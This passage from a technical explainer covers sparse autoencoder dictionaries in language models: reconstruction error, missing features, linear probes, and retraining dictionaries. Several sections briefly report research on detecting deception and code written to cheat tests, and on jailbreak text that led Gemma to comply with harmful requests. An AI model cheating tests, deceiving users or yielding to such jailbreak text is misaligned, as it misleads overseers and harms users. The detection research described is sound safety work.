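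For the second experiment, the researchers chose a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. They trained a new autoencoder on each error for about 100 million tokens. The one trained on the linear error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the nonlinear error. A language model then wrote explanations for 1,000 latents from each autoencoder and used them to predict when the latents would be active. The predictions were about 5 percentage points better for the linear error.

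These small differences support the view that absent features are more common in the linear part. But an autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part still found latents that the language model could describe almost as well, so a concept could be in either part.

The last experiment measured how each part of the error affects the model's predictions. The researchers replaced activations with reconstructions, which increases the model's loss, and then added back one part of the error. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore can't be dismissed as harmless noise.

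### The error that remains as dictionaries grow

Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers, when the number of active latents per token was held fixed, the linear error shrank as the dictionary widened, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. A wider dictionary learns more features, so the added features must previously have been part of the linear error. This is their second reason for expecting the linear error to contain features the dictionary lacks.

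The paper also estimates how much of the error absent features account for. It fits a curve to the unexplained variance at different dictionary widths and extends the curve to see where it levels off. Suppose, as an invented example, that the present dictionary leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, the curve levels off at 22 percent, and the nonlinear error is 15 percent. Absent features then account for 8 percentage points, and 7 points are linear error that remains at any width. The curve also leveled off above the nonlinear error in the actual data.

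If this pattern continues, wider dictionaries will never remove the rest. That is an extrapolation, and in the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although they had few dictionaries to measure it with. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents reduced unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

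Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a large dictionary's error well. If a set of examples all have unusually large errors in one dictionary, they will therefore probably have unusually large errors in a wider one from the same collection.

Changing the training text can help where extra width does not. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same split between linear and nonlinear error to Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries trained on clinical text. These dictionaries left a smaller error than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. This fits the idea that the linear error of a general dictionary contains specialist concepts that its training did not reward it for learning.

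We can learn little about a very rare concept from these percentages. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would have only about a 22 percent chance of appearing at all among 247,000 independently sampled tokens. The split describes the error on ordinary text, and the concept a searcher cares about may not have contributed to that error.

### Which concepts an optimal dictionary can omit

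Whether a concept stays in the error depends on more than its frequency. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that also depends on how the concept varies when each latent is inactive. The condition applies to a dictionary that minimizes squared error plus a sparsity penalty, with an ideal encoder.

Let the missing concept have direction u, and let s be its strength on each token minus its average strength, with variance σ². For a latent with vector d, an optimal dictionary can leave the concept in the error only if

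(λ/2σ²) × (lowest s) ≤ −d·u ≤ (λ/2σ²) × (highest s)

where the lowest and highest values are over the tokens on which that latent is inactive. (Dorrell's λ is half the one used here.)

A concept can be left out because training trades off reconstruction error against a penalty on latent activity. A latent could capture part of the missing concept by varying its activity with it, which would reduce the error if their directions overlap. But activity can't be negative, so if the concept also varies on tokens where the latent is inactive, the latent would have to become active on some of them, which increases the activity penalty. If that increase is larger than the reduction in error, the concept stays in the error.

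Suppose a latent represents "dog" and the missing concept is rain, which is unrelated to dogs. Text can mention rain with or without mentioning a dog, so s covers its full range while the latent is inactive. The two limits are far apart, and rain can stay in the error if its direction is nearly perpendicular to d.

"Labrador" is different because every labrador is a dog. There are no labradors while the "dog" latent is inactive, so s has only one value. The two limits are then equal, and unless −d·u equals them too, changing the "dog" latent would lower the loss. Dorrell concludes that an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent must absorb the labrador direction into it, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

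Suppose a tenth of the dogs are labradors, the labrador direction is perpendicular to "dog" and has strength 3 on labradors, and the dog latent is equally active on every dog. The vector that minimizes the squared error then includes 0.3 of the labrador direction, which is its average over all dogs. The error still contains 2.7 of that direction on labradors and −0.3 on other dogs. A missing subconcept can thus slightly change the direction of its parent's latent, while most of the subconcept stays in the error.

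A wide enough dictionary would give labradors their own latent, but it would also keep splitting concepts further. Whenever two latents are active together, a single latent pointing straight at the activation would need less total activity, as with concept C in the worked example. Dorrell shows that, with unlimited width, giving every activation its own latent is an optimal solution. Additional latents stop reducing the loss only when the error on every activation is at most λ/2 long. Widening the dictionary can therefore greatly reduce the error by splitting concepts it already covers.

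For *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, as each candidate was active on only some of the prompts. Latents also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

### French, German and code

Dorrell's conditions also give a quick way to test whether a dictionary suits a given text. Dorrell tested a dictionary for GPT-2 small trained on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. On that text, none of the 14 million pairs among 3,700 active latents violated a related condition on how latents may overlap. No pairs violated it on English Wikipedia either, but some did on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and code.

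A latent for French loanwords is rarely active on English text. On French Wikipedia, it was active on so many tokens that they included every token that activated a grammatical latent for "as" or "like". In an optimal dictionary for French, no latent would be active on every token that activates another.

The condition on the error failed most clearly on code. The latents involved were active on whitespace in code but represented formatting or individual bytes in the web text. Dorrell takes this as a sign that the error contained structure that a dictionary trained on code could have used.

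Failing this test is useful evidence that a dictionary fits the examples poorly. Passing is much weaker evidence of a good fit, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. Even an optimal dictionary can lack a feature for rain. Dorrell derived the conditions for the basic sparsity penalty, without the particular encoders that most current dictionaries use.

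### Concepts that are not single directions

A concept can also lack a latent even when the reconstruction is good. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) studied concepts with a continuous range of values in Llama 3.1 8B, including years, temperatures, colors and days of the week. Activations for these concepts lay on smooth curves or surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output gradually, so the model uses this structure.

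They distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent such a manifold. In *capture*, the same small group of latents is active throughout the manifold and spans the space that contains it. In *shattering*, each latent covers a separate region. In *dilution*, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole.

The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens of the Pile and kept only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. The improvement leveled off only after they had added far more latents than the manifold has dimensions, which is called dilution. For calendar years, most dictionaries had latents for the last digit, active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone looking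 for a "year" latent would find only these fragments. Looking in the reconstruction error wouldn't help, because the dictionary had reconstructed most of the structure.

The result of a search can depend on what the searcher is looking for. Olah points out, in the same set of notes as the one on dark matter, that any one point on a manifold still has a direction. So a probe for "Tuesday" can work well even if "day of the week" has no direction of its own.

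Bhalla and colleagues also tried to find the groups of latents without knowing the concepts in advance. Comparing the latents' directions helped little, because latents for neighboring parts of a manifold need not point the same way. They had more success with a statistical model that estimates which pairs of latents tend to be active together or exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one is active. It recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method unreliable, since many latents respond to more than one thing, but the best available for now.

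### Vanishing features

In some cases a concept is missing from both the latents' activity and the error. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyze a simplified autoencoder with no sparsity penalty and no constants. The true features have strengths that are zero or positive, and the model packs them into fewer dimensions than there are features. If the feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, an optimal autoencoder can learn exactly the right directions and still give the latents the wrong activities.

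In their first example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. Those two contribute only their difference, 0.2, to the activation, so the latents have activities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect even though the third feature is missing and the second has only a fifth of its strength. The error doesn't reveal this loss because the two features had already canceled in the activation, and a linear probe on that activation could not separate them either.

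In the second example, three directions lie 120 degrees apart and the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The activities are 0.3, 0 and 0. This time the error contains a quarter of the activation's squared length. It points about equally toward the second feature and away from the third, so it doesn't resemble either one.

Cui and colleagues prove that the optimal autoencoder recovers every feature if features are so rare that two are almost never present at once. With more overlap, recovery is not guaranteed. Their autoencoder is much simpler than the ones in use, so the examples show what can happen but not how often. They also suggest a practical check, which is to run the autoencoder on text where the concept appears with as little else as possible. A latent that is inactive on long passages with many other concepts may activate on a plain sentence.

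### When the error blocks an explanation

The reconstruction error matters most when the model's behavior depends on it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues try to explain individual outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku by drawing a graph of which latents influence which others. The latents come from a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the model's layers compute. Wherever the prediction is wrong, they add an error node to make up the difference. An error node can influence later latents, but it has no interpretation, and the graph doesn't show what produced it.

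One prompt asked for a program to search for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They attribute such errors partly to dictionaries too small to cover every concept the model represents, and they also note that this prompt is very unlike typical text. The model must have detected something in the scrambled words that led it to refuse. The graph can't show whether this was a concept without a latent or a familiar concept that the dictionary failed to reconstruct because of the strange spelling.

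A forum post from an AI Safety Camp project, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, looked at a much more ordinary task, in which Gemma 2 2B had to choose the right verb form after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers replaced the errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. The score fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance without information about the particular sentence. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original activity raised the score to roughly 0.8.

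So the errors in earlier layers helped produce those later latents, but this doesn't show what the errors contained. They may include features that the dictionaries missed. But the authors find it odd that about a dozen dictionaries in successive layers would all miss something as common as verb agreement. Their preferred explanation is that the model builds up the later features over several layers, and that a dictionary for any one layer doesn't capture the intermediate steps as features.

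A third possibility is that removing the error gives later layers an unnatural input. Engels and colleagues cite a finding by Gurnee that reconstructions harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up work, this gap disappeared when the random changes followed the difference between two real activations. In the verb task, however, inserting the error from a sentence with the other verb form pushed the model toward that form, which suggests the error carried information about the sentence. These results are preliminary. A commenter suggested testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, which the authors had not done.

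### Checking the error for one concept

The size of the error can't identify a concept, however large it is. A more useful test compares the error on texts with and without the concept. Because every activation is exactly the sum of its reconstruction and its error, the difference between the two sets of texts splits in the same way:

Δx = Δx̂ + Δe

Here Δx is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on matched texts without it, and the other two terms are the same differences for the reconstruction and the error. The share of the difference that the dictionary has lost is

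(Δx·Δe) / (Δx·Δx)

In the worked example, comparing concept D with the average of the other three gives Δx = (−5, 3) and Δe = (−4, 0). The error contains 20/34, or 59 percent, of the difference, although only about 20 percent of the variance over all four texts was unexplained.

With few examples, some of the difference will be due to chance. The searcher can shuffle the labels "with" and "without" many times to see how large Δe usually becomes, then repeat the real comparison on new examples. The two sets of texts must also be matched as closely as the prompts in a dictionary search. Probes trained separately on the reconstruction and the error can detect information that a difference of averages misses.

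If a large share of the difference between well-matched texts with and without the concept falls in the reconstruction error, that is good evidence that the dictionary has lost much of what distinguishes the concept at that layer. It does not show that the model uses this information. A share near zero suggests that the dictionary has kept the information, though several latents may divide the concept between them.

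## Testing the model without the dictionary

A linear probe needs only activations and labeled examples, so it can detect a concept even if no latent represents it. To check whether the model lacks the concept or only the dictionary does, the searcher trains the same kind of probe on the full activation, on its reconstruction and on the reconstruction error. If the probe works on the activation but not on the reconstruction, the dictionary has lost something that the activation contains. If it fails on the activation too, the dictionary is probably not the reason the search found nothing, at least at that layer and token.

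### Comparing the three probes

All three probes should use the same layer, tokens and examples. The searcher should test them on held-out examples and on shifted ones, which come from another source or differ in topic, wording or language. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random instance of the concept above a random non-instance. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

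| Full activation | Reconstruction | Error | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near chance | The dictionary has kept the information. Several latents may share the concept, or the search missed its latent. |
| High | Near chance | High | The dictionary has lost the concept. |
| High | High | High | Both parts contain information about the concept, and the dictionary may have lost some of it. |
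| High | High on held-out examples, lower on shifted ones | Any | The dictionary has lost part of what identifies the concept in new settings. |
| High | Near chance | Near chance | Detecting the concept takes both parts together. |
| High on held-out examples, near chance on shifted ones | Any | Any | The probe probably learned something peculiar to its training examples. |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | The activation has no linear trace of the concept here. The model may lack it, or represent it nonlinearly or somewhere else. |

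A probe's high score on the error is weak evidence by itself that the dictionary is missing a concept. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are slightly shorter vectors than the original activations, so the error contains a faint copy even of concepts that the dictionary represents well. This copy is in what Engels and colleagues call the linear part of the error, and a probe can still detect it by using larger weights.

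A more informative test measures how much the error adds to the reconstruction. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed a method that measures what a representation contains beyond some baseline. Their baseline was the identity of each word, but here it would be the reconstruction. The searcher would compare a probe on the reconstruction alone with one that gets the reconstruction and the error side by side.

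The dictionary's unexplained variance can't replace these tests. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same sparsity and squared error while each preserves a linear readout that the other damages. In dictionaries for GPT-2, adding a training loss term that rewards preserving readouts reduced average readout distortion by about 11 percent without increasing reconstruction error.

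A searcher who already has a probe can also split its score without any retraining. Since x = x̂ + e, where e is the error,

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a published probe that detects code written to cheat on its tests, using activations from Qwen3 8B. The probe's margin between cheating and correct code was 3.84, of which 1.00 came from the reconstruction and 2.84, or 74 percent, from the error. When they removed the latents most aligned with the probe, about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction changed, but almost none of its predictions on the full activation did. These results show what one particular probe depends on, but a new probe trained on the reconstruction might still detect the concept in another way, so it is worth testing both.

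### A worked example with a shift

In the earlier worked example with four texts, most of what distinguishes concept D falls in the error. A searcher could fit separate probes to the activations, reconstructions and errors, each separating D from the other texts by the widest margin. The probes for activations and reconstructions happen to use the same weights, −4 times the first number plus 3 times the second, with a cut-off of 12.5 for activations and 4.5 for reconstructions. The probe for errors uses minus the first number, with a cut-off of 2.

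The searcher then tries a new text about D from another source, whose activation is (−4, 1) instead of (−4, 3):

| Text | Score on activation (cut-off 12.5) | Score on reconstruction (cut-off 4.5) | Score on error (cut-off 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| New text about D | 19 | 3 | 3.04 |

On the four original texts, every probe detects D perfectly, although D's lead over the nearest other texts is 64 percent smaller on the reconstruction (9 instead of 25). On the new text, the probes on the activation and the error still detect D, but the probe on the reconstruction misses it. Latent 3, which was active only on B in the original texts, is also active on the new text and pulls the reconstruction toward B. Someone who tested only on texts like the original four would have concluded that the dictionary kept D intact.

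### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

Much the same thing happened with a real model in a 2025 study by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested whether dictionaries help with a practical task, in this case detecting harmful intent in users' requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

Their harmful requests came from HarmBench, a collection for testing models' safeguards, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they altered some harmful requests by adding text meant to defeat the model's safeguards. They also turned some harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 held-out ones. Another 3,850 shifted examples came from different collections and used alterations absent from training.

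Linear probes at layer 20 had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and held-out examples and just over 0.999 on the shifted ones. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Combinations of latents fit the training data and did nearly perfectly on held-out examples. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that about 20 latents were needed, though their detailed results show that 5 closed most of the gap. On the shifted examples, these combinations were clearly worse than the linear probes.

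A probe on the reconstruction can use everything the dictionary has kept, not just a few latents. It also did worse than a probe on the full activation, by these amounts of AUC:

| Dictionary | Training examples | Held-out examples | Shifted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original dictionary, the probe would rank a harmless request above a harmful one in about 1 in 20 pairs from the shifted distribution, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 for the probe on the full activation. The two probes performed almost equally well on held-out examples from the original distribution. The researchers did not report a probe on the error, so the study does not directly show what the error contained.

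### Training on chats closed only part of the gap

Smith and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the training text. The original dictionaries for the chat model were trained only on pretraining text in the format of a user's message, without real conversations. As with the refusal direction, training on chats helped, closing about half the gap between the probes on latents and the probes on full activations. The loss in the reconstruction shrank less, by about a fifth on shifted examples.

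The researchers tried several ways of adding chats to the dictionaries' training, and none clearly improved the probes. They trained some dictionaries from scratch on chats alone and trained existing ones further on chats. They also varied the starting dictionary and the point in training at which the chats began. In some runs they reset a random share of the latents, in case the existing latents were all in use and could not adapt to new concepts, but this could make the dictionary harder to interpret. They recommend training a dictionary on pretraining text first, then briefly on chats.

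The researchers also added the prompts used to train the probes to the dictionary's training text, in some cases many times over, and found no significant improvement. If the dictionary had no latent for harmful requests only because they were too rare in its training text, this should have helped. The result suggests that rarity isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence is weak because the experiment was noisy and the extra training was short.

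The dictionaries did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two kinds of request seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realized that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probes might have relied on the same differences and done worse on shifted examples.

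### Three readings of the gap

The simplest explanation is that the dictionary failed. It may lack directions that the model uses to represent harmful intent, or its latents may mix those directions with others. The probe's worse performance on the reconstructed activations than on the original ones supports this explanation, because a probe could have done equally well on both if the dictionary had kept all the relevant information.

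But single latents could also have failed because the model has no basic concept of harmful intent. In that case, the linear probe combines many simpler concepts, such as violence, danger and secrecy, and a perfect dictionary would have latents for these but none for harmful intent. There is some evidence that deception is mixed in this way. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032. Matching a probe to each kind raised it by 0.108, though they chose the matches after seeing the results.

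The model could also have a concept of its own that differs slightly from the human one. A commenter on the post called this "schmarmful intent" and imagined that it had a correlation of 0.98 with the human labels. Even a perfect latent for this concept would score worse than a probe trained on those labels. The commenter proposed predicting the model's later behavior, such as whether it refuses, instead of the human labels. A latent that predicts refusals well but matches the labels less well would suggest that the dictionary has found the model's own concept.

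Smith and colleagues guess that there are several causes. They add that a sparse dictionary can represent misleading cues just as well as the real signal, so choosing a few latents doesn't guarantee choosing the right ones. They also note that linear probes would be unlikely to generalize so well if harmful intent were only a vague label that people apply inconsistently.

### Nanda and Marks on completeness

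Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, and Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed about what these experiments had tested. Nanda distinguished three early hopes for sparse autoencoders: that they would discover unexpected concepts, represent them crisply and break activations down completely. He still considered discovery promising, but thought that a complete and crisp breakdown should have detected harmful intent better.

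Marks replied that experiments with a few latents do not test crispness or completeness. Even if a dictionary divided activations perfectly into understandable latents with nothing missing, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. In Marks's view, the experiments tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false for reasons unrelated to sparse autoencoders.

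Nanda answered that he had lost confidence in the method not only because of the harmful-intent study, but also because of failures on other tasks and known problems such as missing features and absorption. He would have accepted a small disadvantage, but he took a large one to mean that the dictionary lacked the right concepts for an important task, either because it was poorly trained or because harmful intent isn't a true concept for the model. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction and unclear latents are evidence against sparse autoencoders in particular.

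Marks seems to be right that the classifiers that used a few latents are a poor test of whether the dictionary is complete. Nanda acknowledges that harmful intent may not be a basic concept, and in that case even a complete dictionary would fail this test. The objection doesn't apply to the probes on the reconstruction, because they weren't limited to a few latents. If nothing were missing, the reconstruction would equal the activation, and probes on each would get the same score. The loss of 0.048 is therefore the study's best evidence that the dictionary is incomplete, and the failure of single latents is much weaker evidence.

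### Probes and latents on other concepts

Harmful intent might be an unusual case, so a test across many concepts is useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on latents with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognizing basketball players to judging whether one statement follows from another. Each latent probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

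They tested whether a researcher would gain anything from adding these probes to the available methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a probe on latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The latents also gave no overall advantage when data were scarce, the classes were unequal in size or some labels were wrong.

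Ordinary probes also tended to do better on eight tasks with shifted test data. One task was to recognize sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its label described mentions of living rooms, but the latent was specific to the English phrase. A search of the dictionary would therefore find a feature for the concept if it used English examples, but not if it used French ones.

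A latent can also get a low score because the labels are wrong. One latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset. When three language models voted on a sample of the sentences, their vote differed from about a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent matched the vote more often than the ordinary probe did. Before concluding that a dictionary lacks a concept, a searcher should read some of the examples that the best latent seems to get wrong.

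In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 questions about written passages, half of them unanswerable, to look for latents that detect this in dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2. At layer 31, the best latents were about 80 percent accurate on similar questions, and linear probes were about 90 percent accurate.

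Results on other kinds of question varied widely for both the probe and the latents. The probe and several latents did well on equations with missing variables. Some latents matched the probe on another set of questions about passages, but the top latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. A few latents did fairly well on questions about whether the model would know a celebrity's age, but the probe did badly.

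At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for three of the other kinds of question, but the original search had not selected them. A search with examples from one source can miss latents that other examples would reveal. Their results also show that a linear probe isn't always a reliable standard. If the probe on the full activation fails on shifted data, we can learn little about the dictionary from a similar failure by the latents.

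### What a high probe score establishes

A probe can score well without detecting the concept, for example by memorizing its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses this problem with a control task, in which every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

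Hewitt and Liang tried this with parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3 percent accurate on the real task but 92.8 percent on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The linear probe was much more selective at nearly the same accuracy, which is a reason to start with one, even though it will miss concepts that the model represents nonlinearly.

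*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of these control tasks. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the best strategy is memorization and the task no longer resembles language. The method also needs adapting for a concept such as deception, where the examples are whole prompts that seldom repeat. If every prompt had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new prompts. A more useful control gives random labels to the templates or topics the prompts come from. If the probe does well on new prompts from those templates, it can recognize the template, and may be doing so in the real task too.

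A test with random labels doesn't show whether the two classes differ consistently in some way unrelated to the concept. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, each represented by one benchmark. The probes were 100 percent accurate. After they removed what was predictable from the source of each question, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance.

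They conclude that the probes had detected format. But each kind of reasoning was represented by only one benchmark, so removing the source also removes any real difference between the kinds, and the experiment can't rule out that the model distinguishes them. A better set of examples would include several sources for each kind, with some held back for testing.

### Information and use

Even with good controls, a probe shows only that the activations contain information about a concept. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input:

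- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property.

A successful probe satisfies the first condition, that the activations contain information about the property. The second is that the model uses this information. Harding tests it by changing the activations so that they contain less information about the property, then checking whether the model gets worse at the task. The change must leave the other information in the activations intact, which is difficult because the same numbers carry information about many properties.

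Misrepresentation matters because a representation should help explain a model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could test this explanation by correcting the representation and checking whether the model then accepts the sentence.

Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and other philosophers accept only some of them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a tradition in which representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On this view, probes provide direct evidence about what a model represents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) uses criteria similar to Harding's information and use, but treats misrepresentation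 as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops misrepresentation, and objects to tying representation to a particular task because this makes claims less general.

Tying evidence to a task helps an auditor, because a model might use information about deception when it summarizes a story but not when it answers a user. "The model represents deception" could describe either case, so the auditor should say which task the evidence comes from.

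### Testing use by intervention

Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence that a model uses a concept than probing does, provided the intervention removes what it is supposed to remove. A common method is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see how much worse the model does. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually leaves the information in place. In small models trained on tasks such as matching brackets, a new probe trained after the deletion was about as accurate as the old one, with accuracy changing by no more than 0.02 in 58 of 60 cases.

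Activations can hold the same information several times. If a model stores y twice, as (y, y), a probe may use only the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can use the second, and perhaps so can the model. Unchanged performance would therefore not show that the model didn't need y. A large loss would be ambiguous too, since the model may depend on the copy that the researcher deleted.

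Jiang instead deletes one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance, then compares the damage with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained language models that Jiang trained further on these tasks, this reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 percent, while random deletions reduced it by less than 3 percent. Some of these representations had looked irrelevant when only one direction was deleted. The layer where a probe worked best was also not the layer where deletion did the most damage, so a high probe score is a poor guide to where the model uses a concept. The procedure can still leave information in nonlinear form.

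Interventions can also test whether the latents nearest to a probe are ones that the model uses. In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and took a published probe for truth. Deleting the probe's direction changed 18 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. They then removed sets of 16 latents from a dictionary of about 16,000:

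| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Latents aligned with the probe that the model's answer was also sensitive to | 12.1% |
| The latents most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| Random latents | 0.7% |

The latents most aligned with the probe affected its score more than those in the second row did, but changed fewer of the model's answers. A searcher who ranks latents by cosine similarity to a probe could therefore pick ones that affect the probe more than the model. Choosing latents by both alignment and activity worked better, changing 17.6 percent of answers. These figures come from one model, one layer and one task. Removing latents mostly turned "true" into "false" and did not make the answers more accurate.

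### Evidence from behavior

A model's behavior is evidence of what it represents, and can be tested without access to its activations. If a model correctly answers varied questions about a rare chemical, it must have information about that chemical, even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet's list of London boroughs was evidence of this kind. Behavior can also be a reason to keep looking for a concept after a probe fails, since the probe may have been at the wrong layer or the representation may be nonlinear.

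But a correct answer doesn't show much about where the model holds the information, or whether it is active at other times. In a discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the study with 113 tasks, one commenter doubted that a model would linearly represent whether the second half of a text follows from the first unless prompted to look for this. A model might therefore answer a direct question about entailment correctly but have no trace of the concept in its activations while it reads ordinary text. If the searcher's examples never lead the model to use the concept, both the dictionary search and the probe could fail to find it.

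Poor performance is even less reliable as evidence that a concept is missing. When Gemma was instructed to deceive, its true-or-false answers were 40 percent accurate, but the truth probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. In the harmful-intent study, some of the added text led the model to comply with harmful requests, but the linear probes still identified those requests almost perfectly. Someone who saw only the replies might have concluded that the model could not recognize the falsehoods or the harm.

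## Retraining or extending the dictionary and searching again

If a probe can detect a concept in the activations but no latent represents it, a researcher can retrain or extend the dictionary to make such a latent more likely, then search again. They can train a wider dictionary, train on different text, or add latents to the existing dictionary. The compute required differs by a factor of hundreds between these options, and some improve reconstruction without adding anything new that a search could find.

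### A wider dictionary

Training a much wider dictionary on general text takes more computing power than any other option. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their dictionary of 16 million latents. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 dictionaries on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, which took over 20 percent as much computing power as training GPT-3. Most researchers can only choose a wider dictionary from a public collection. This takes almost no computing power, so it is worth trying first.

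For a very rare concept, retraining on text where the concept is more common takes far less compute than widening the dictionary. By the frequency threshold found for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents. If the same concept appears once in 10,000 tokens of specialist text, about 10,000 live latents would be enough. Nobody has tested the threshold on such small dictionaries, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands for widening the dictionary to be the better choice.

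### A new dictionary for one subject

A searcher with plenty of specialist text can train a new dictionary on that text alone. *Resurrecting the Salmon* did this with about 195,000 medical questions and answers (49 million tokens). It trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with widths from about 16,000 to a million, and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same widths.

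The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance at every level of sparsity, though they were trained on roughly a hundredth as much text. Their reconstruction error was smaller and less of it was linear, which suggests they had learned medical features the general dictionaries lacked. The researchers' examples from the medical dictionaries include latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear. Their examples from Gemma Scope, on the same kind of text, include latents for the word "often" and for forms of "get".

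The comparison favors the medical dictionaries, though, because dictionaries tend to do best on the kind of text they were trained on. About 94 percent of the examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, so some of the gain may come from learning what exam questions look like. The researchers reported no tests on other text. A dedicated latent has to be mostly inactive elsewhere, and a searcher can't check that with a dictionary that works only on medical text.

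### Adding relevant text to a general mix

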